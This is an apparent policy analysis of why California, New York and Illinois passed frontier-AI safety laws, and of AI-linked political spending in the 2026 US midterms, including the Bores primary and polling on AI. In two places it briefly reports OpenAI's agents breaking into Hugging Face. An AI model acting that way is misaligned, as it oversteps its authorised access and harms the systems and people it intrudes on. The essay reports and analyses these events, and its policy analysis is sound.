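| Advocates drafted and pushed it | Follows their proposals, even in quiet years | Advocacy groups, with wording from their earlier drafts | Most of the companies it covers |
| Companies accepted light rules | Passes once the costliest parts have gone | Legislators who copy company policies or lobbyists' amendments | Few of the companies it covers |
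| Incidents and stronger models changed minds | Follows an event or a new capability | Officials responding to that event | Fewer than before, because some have changed sides |
| Voters and other groups supplied pressure | Follows a campaign or an election | Drafters who add provisions on jobs, children or energy bills | Politicians who fear voters less than donors |

A law can have more than one cause, so it helps to ask what would have happened without each one. There might have been no law, a weaker or stronger law, or the same law later. Authorship can also mislead, because a legislator who copies a company's policy may be passing an advocate's idea. METR devised the safety framework before companies adopted it.

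### SB 53 as a worked example

California's SB 53 is a good test case because its history is well documented and its author, Senator Wiener, had tried a stricter bill a year earlier. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) names Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's "source", meaning its sponsors. All three were already sponsors in April 2025, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* recorded no timely opposition. Encode and the Secure AI Project work on AI safety. Economic Security California Action also wanted wider access to computing power, which it put first in its *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025). The same statement credited a "multi-year campaign of advocacy" by Wiener and the sponsors. Sponsors have a reason to claim credit, but these groups had backed the bill before it attracted much attention.

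Advocates had even more control over the text of SB 1047. A hostile critic quoted in the newsletter From the New World wrote that the Center for AI Safety and its director, Dan Hendrycks, "drafted the bill in all but name". The centre's political arm did sponsor the bill.

Much of SB 53's content came from the recommendations of Newsom's working group. In a letter reproduced in the Senate analysis, the Secure AI Project matched the bill's main provisions to those recommendations, though the group did not endorse any particular bill. The group existed only because of the fight over SB 1047, so advocates helped bring about its report even though they did not write it.

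The companies' positions changed more than the sponsors' did. In July 2025 Wiener asked for views on SB 53 from major technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, which had all opposed SB 1047. Most of the companies stayed neutral, according to Project Liberty's newsletter (2025). A Meta spokesperson called the bill a step towards balanced regulation in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic's letter mentions confidential summaries of risks from internal use, so the company apparently endorsed the version Wiener had cut down in September.

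OpenAI's position is less clear. GovTech names OpenAI and Meta among the most vocal opponents of the bill, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) lists OpenAI as having no public stance on SB 53. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reports that OpenAI wrote to Newsom, without naming the bill, that companies meeting federal or European standards should count as complying with state rules. The final law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules that are at least as strict, but not European ones.

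The official lists of opponents contain business and trade groups but no leading AI developer. Their absence is only limited evidence that they accepted the legislation, because a company can leave the unpopular work of opposing a safety bill to its trade association.

The votes suggest the bill became more controversial as it grew. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025, when it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and public computing. After Wiener added the disclosure duties, the Assembly passed it 45 to 7. The Senate approved the final text 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

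Unions and child-safety groups helped too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than fifty supporters of SB 53, including three labour organisations and about ten groups concerned with children or young people. Five days before Newsom signed the bill, a coalition sent him a letter, published as Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025). The coalition argued that policymakers had failed to act when social media began, and that the same companies were now leading the race in AI. That gave Newsom a reason to sign even if he doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. Labour also got three of the 14 seats on the body planning the public computing cluster. But others had sponsored the bill, and its main duties don't concern jobs or children.

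Incidents explain these results the least. Newsom signed SB 53 more than nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that breach cannot have influenced him. Stronger models may have influenced him. He had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, and in June 2025 the working group wrote that evidence was growing for risks such as AI-enabled hacking and loss of control.

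On this evidence, advocates are the main reason California had a frontier bill to sign, and company opposition is the main reason its requirements were so light. We cannot be sure that company opposition explains why Newsom vetoed the first bill but signed the second, because the text had changed and he now had a report of his own to rely on. But the second bill would probably not have reached him if advocates had given up after the veto.

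### What the incidents of 2026 can explain

None of the three state laws was a response to the Hugging Face breach. New York's final text dates from March 2026, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack. But the Illinois legislature voted after Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so the arrival of stronger models could have helped the bill pass.

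Incidents are a much better explanation for what happened later in 2026: the pauses in training, California's lawsuit and OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53. But advocates had done some of the preparation. Charbel, who trains people for AI safety work, argues on the forum LessWrong that in a crisis officials adopt plans that people they trust already support. He counts 39 members of Congress, 18 of them Republicans, who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. These members may not all support legislation, but most of the growth in their number must have come before the breach.

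### The comparison with Colorado

A general desire to regulate AI doesn't seem to explain these results on its own, because other kinds of AI law did less well. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and observers expected many states to copy it. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, had predicted a year of Colorado-style consumer protection bills but acknowledged that they made little progress. It counted 33 of them in 2025 and only a dozen frontier safety bills, in nine states, but the dozen included SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

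Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado's legislators delayed their AI law and then, while lawsuits against it were still pending, replaced it in May 2026 with one based on giving people notice.

A narrow law that puts little burden on the companies it covers is easier to pass and keep, whatever its subject. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on a few very large developers, most of which already had safety frameworks. Colorado-style bills mainly target "deployers", the many businesses that use AI to deal with customers, so they give a lot of employers, lenders and shops a reason to object. The difference in outcomes therefore doesn't show that legislators care more about catastrophe than about discrimination.

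California and Colorado also both ended up with rules that rely heavily on disclosure. California dropped its proposed duty of care before passing a law, whereas Colorado passed stricter rules and then replaced them. Frontier safety advocates may therefore have had no more influence than consumer groups, but settled sooner for what a state could sustain. The main evidence against this reading is Illinois, where legislators added an outside audit that developers were not already required to undergo.

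Still, the catastrophic-risk agenda has held up better in several places. The EU delayed its rules on high-risk products but kept the duties on the most advanced models, and Britain's institute dropped work on bias while continuing to study loss of control. Concern about weapons and hacking appeals to governments that have little interest in regulating discrimination, which helps safety advocates, although they did not create that appeal.

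### Political money and the Bores primary

Two networks of political committees fought over AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports stricter rules. Its co-founder is Brad Carson, whose advocacy group campaigned against federal preemption of state laws. The figures in the table come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

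| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic | $125 million |
| Spent on the midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future has the better record of backing winners, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and had said little about AI. Some of them may not help it much. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

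The best-known contest was the June primary in Manhattan, where Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, sought a Democratic nomination for Congress. He lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. The attacks may not explain his loss, though Bores blamed AI "oligarchs". Leicht writes in *The Flood*, an essay on safety spending, that the winner, Micah Lasher, had been the presumptive nominee from the start. Leicht puts the spending for Bores at $19 million, perhaps because he includes other groups. A commenter replying to Charbel claims that Bores lost by four points when people had expected ten or fifteen, which would suggest that the attacks backfired, but the commenter gives no source for those expectations.

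The victory was expensive for Leading the Future. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after strong objections from OpenAI's employees. The lost donation was about three times what the network had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

### The November results

Scott Wiener won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi is leaving. He led Connie Chan by 55 per cent to 44 with about 57 per cent of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. Chan conceded but expected the gap to narrow. Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

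Wiener's win shows that a politician can sponsor AI safety laws and still win election, but not that voters chose him because of those laws. He is at least as well known for his work on housing and transgender rights, as the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) shows. California's union federation had supported SB 53, but labour backed Chan, so the coalition behind the bill did not carry over to its author.

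Manny Rutinel, a Colorado legislator, also won with Public First's help. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that he made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign. NDTV Profit counts his victory as a gain for AI safety, but the Colorado law he helped write dealt with discrimination and was largely gone by the time he was elected.

Neither network deserves much credit for the Democratic majorities in November. According to an Intercept analysis reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *US midterms* (The Straits Times) notes that the economy and the war in Iran hurt Republicans.

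### What voters said about AI

Polls show a public that is hostile to AI, though often for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. The answers depend a good deal on the question:

- **Harm or help:** Two-thirds of voters in the NBC News exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports. The question does not separate an AI-assisted attack from lost jobs.
- **Importance to the vote:** In the same poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their House vote, and 23 per cent called them crucial. They still came last of five issues, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). Because the poll combined AI with data centres, a voter worried about electricity prices and one worried about rogue models would have given the same answer.
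- **Data centres nearby:** In an August 2026 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent opposed building data centres in their own communities, including 52 per cent of Republicans. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, and 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. The researchers describe the survey in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

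The researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. This is a correlation, and a Democrat may oppose data centres partly because Trump supports them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

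A 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, cited in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, found that existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Public anger therefore cannot explain why the state laws focus on mass casualties and loss of control. It may have more effect on Congress in 2027, because members now have an electoral reason to support some kind of AI law, but safety advocates would still have to persuade them to include catastrophic risk.

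### Support inside the companies

The dispute over Brockman's donation is good evidence that some AI company employees want stricter rules than their executives have supported. Current and former employees had also backed SB 1047, which several of their companies opposed. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" is further evidence of employee support for stricter rules.

A public letter doesn't show what employees who did not sign it think, or whether it led managers to do anything. The pressure on Brockman is more informative because a decision followed. A company's political choices can hurt it if they upset staff who are hard to replace. The influence of these staff also makes it harder to separate advocates from companies, since some of them share the safety community's worries and work for the businesses it wants to regulate.

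### If Anthropic counts as part of the community

Anthropic makes this problem much larger. If it is outside the safety community, half of Public First Action's $80 million came from an outside company with commercial interests, and the fight with Leading the Future looks partly like a contest between rival AI firms. Anthropic's support for SB 53 would then be evidence that companies accepted rules they already followed. The safety community would still have sponsored the bill, but would have needed a company's help to pass it in a much reduced form.

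If Anthropic is a member, the community outspent its main opponent in the midterms, had a leading developer on its side in Sacramento and took part directly in the talks that produced the Illinois audit. But the community is then also partly responsible for the dilution, because Anthropic asked for several of the changes that weakened SB 1047. It is also less committed to its 2023 demands, since Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause in 2026.

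The fairest test of whether Anthropic acted out of concern for safety seems to be whether it gave something up in each case. It gave up little by endorsing SB 53, because the law formalised what the company already did. Its opposition to federal preemption in 2025 is better evidence of a safety motive, because a single national rule would have been simpler for it. But the company may have expected state rules to burden its competitors more.

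### Whether safety money provokes its own opposition

Leicht thinks more money could weaken the community. He expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when their employers go public, and many of them to spend heavily on safety. Only a few advocacy groups and political committees are ready to take the money. If it all goes through them, he argues, opponents can easily identify the cause, raise money against it and cancel out its spending with a fraction of the sum. Election races would then become fights about AI, and politicians would learn to avoid the subject.

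He also worries that the largest groups are tied to one strategy. They built an alliance with unions, child-safety campaigns and populists to stop the federal moratorium, and most of these allies would never trade state powers for federal rules on frontier models. His example is Americans for Responsible Innovation's advertising campaign against Representative Lori Trahan, which attacked the preemption provisions in her draft bill without discussing the safety provisions. He would prefer many separate groups that could appeal to different parties and sometimes disagree with one another.

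Leicht fairly sets out the reply to his own argument. Its supporters expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation. They argue that no Democrat can win a majority against labour, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion together, so a single well-funded effort allied with some of these groups has the best chance. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues similarly in Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's power unless they join with other constituencies. Campaign operatives add that leaving Bores undefended would have let Leading the Future build a reputation for ending careers. Leicht answers that extra money does little once a politician cares about the issue, as the failure to elect Bores suggests.

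The Bores race supports his point that spending brings weak returns. It is less convincing as evidence that safety money creates its own opposition, because the industry had its own reasons to spend. Leading the Future was founded in August 2025 to punish candidates who favoured regulation, and was modelled on an aggressive cryptocurrency committee. By November its network had lost two major donors, while Public First had helped elect ten members of Congress.

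The evidence is mixed on whether allies will push catastrophic risk aside, as some fear. Unions and parents' groups backed SB 53, and its main duties still concerned only catastrophic risk. But in the campaign against Trahan, a safety group ran an advertisement that urged viewers to oppose preemption and ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.
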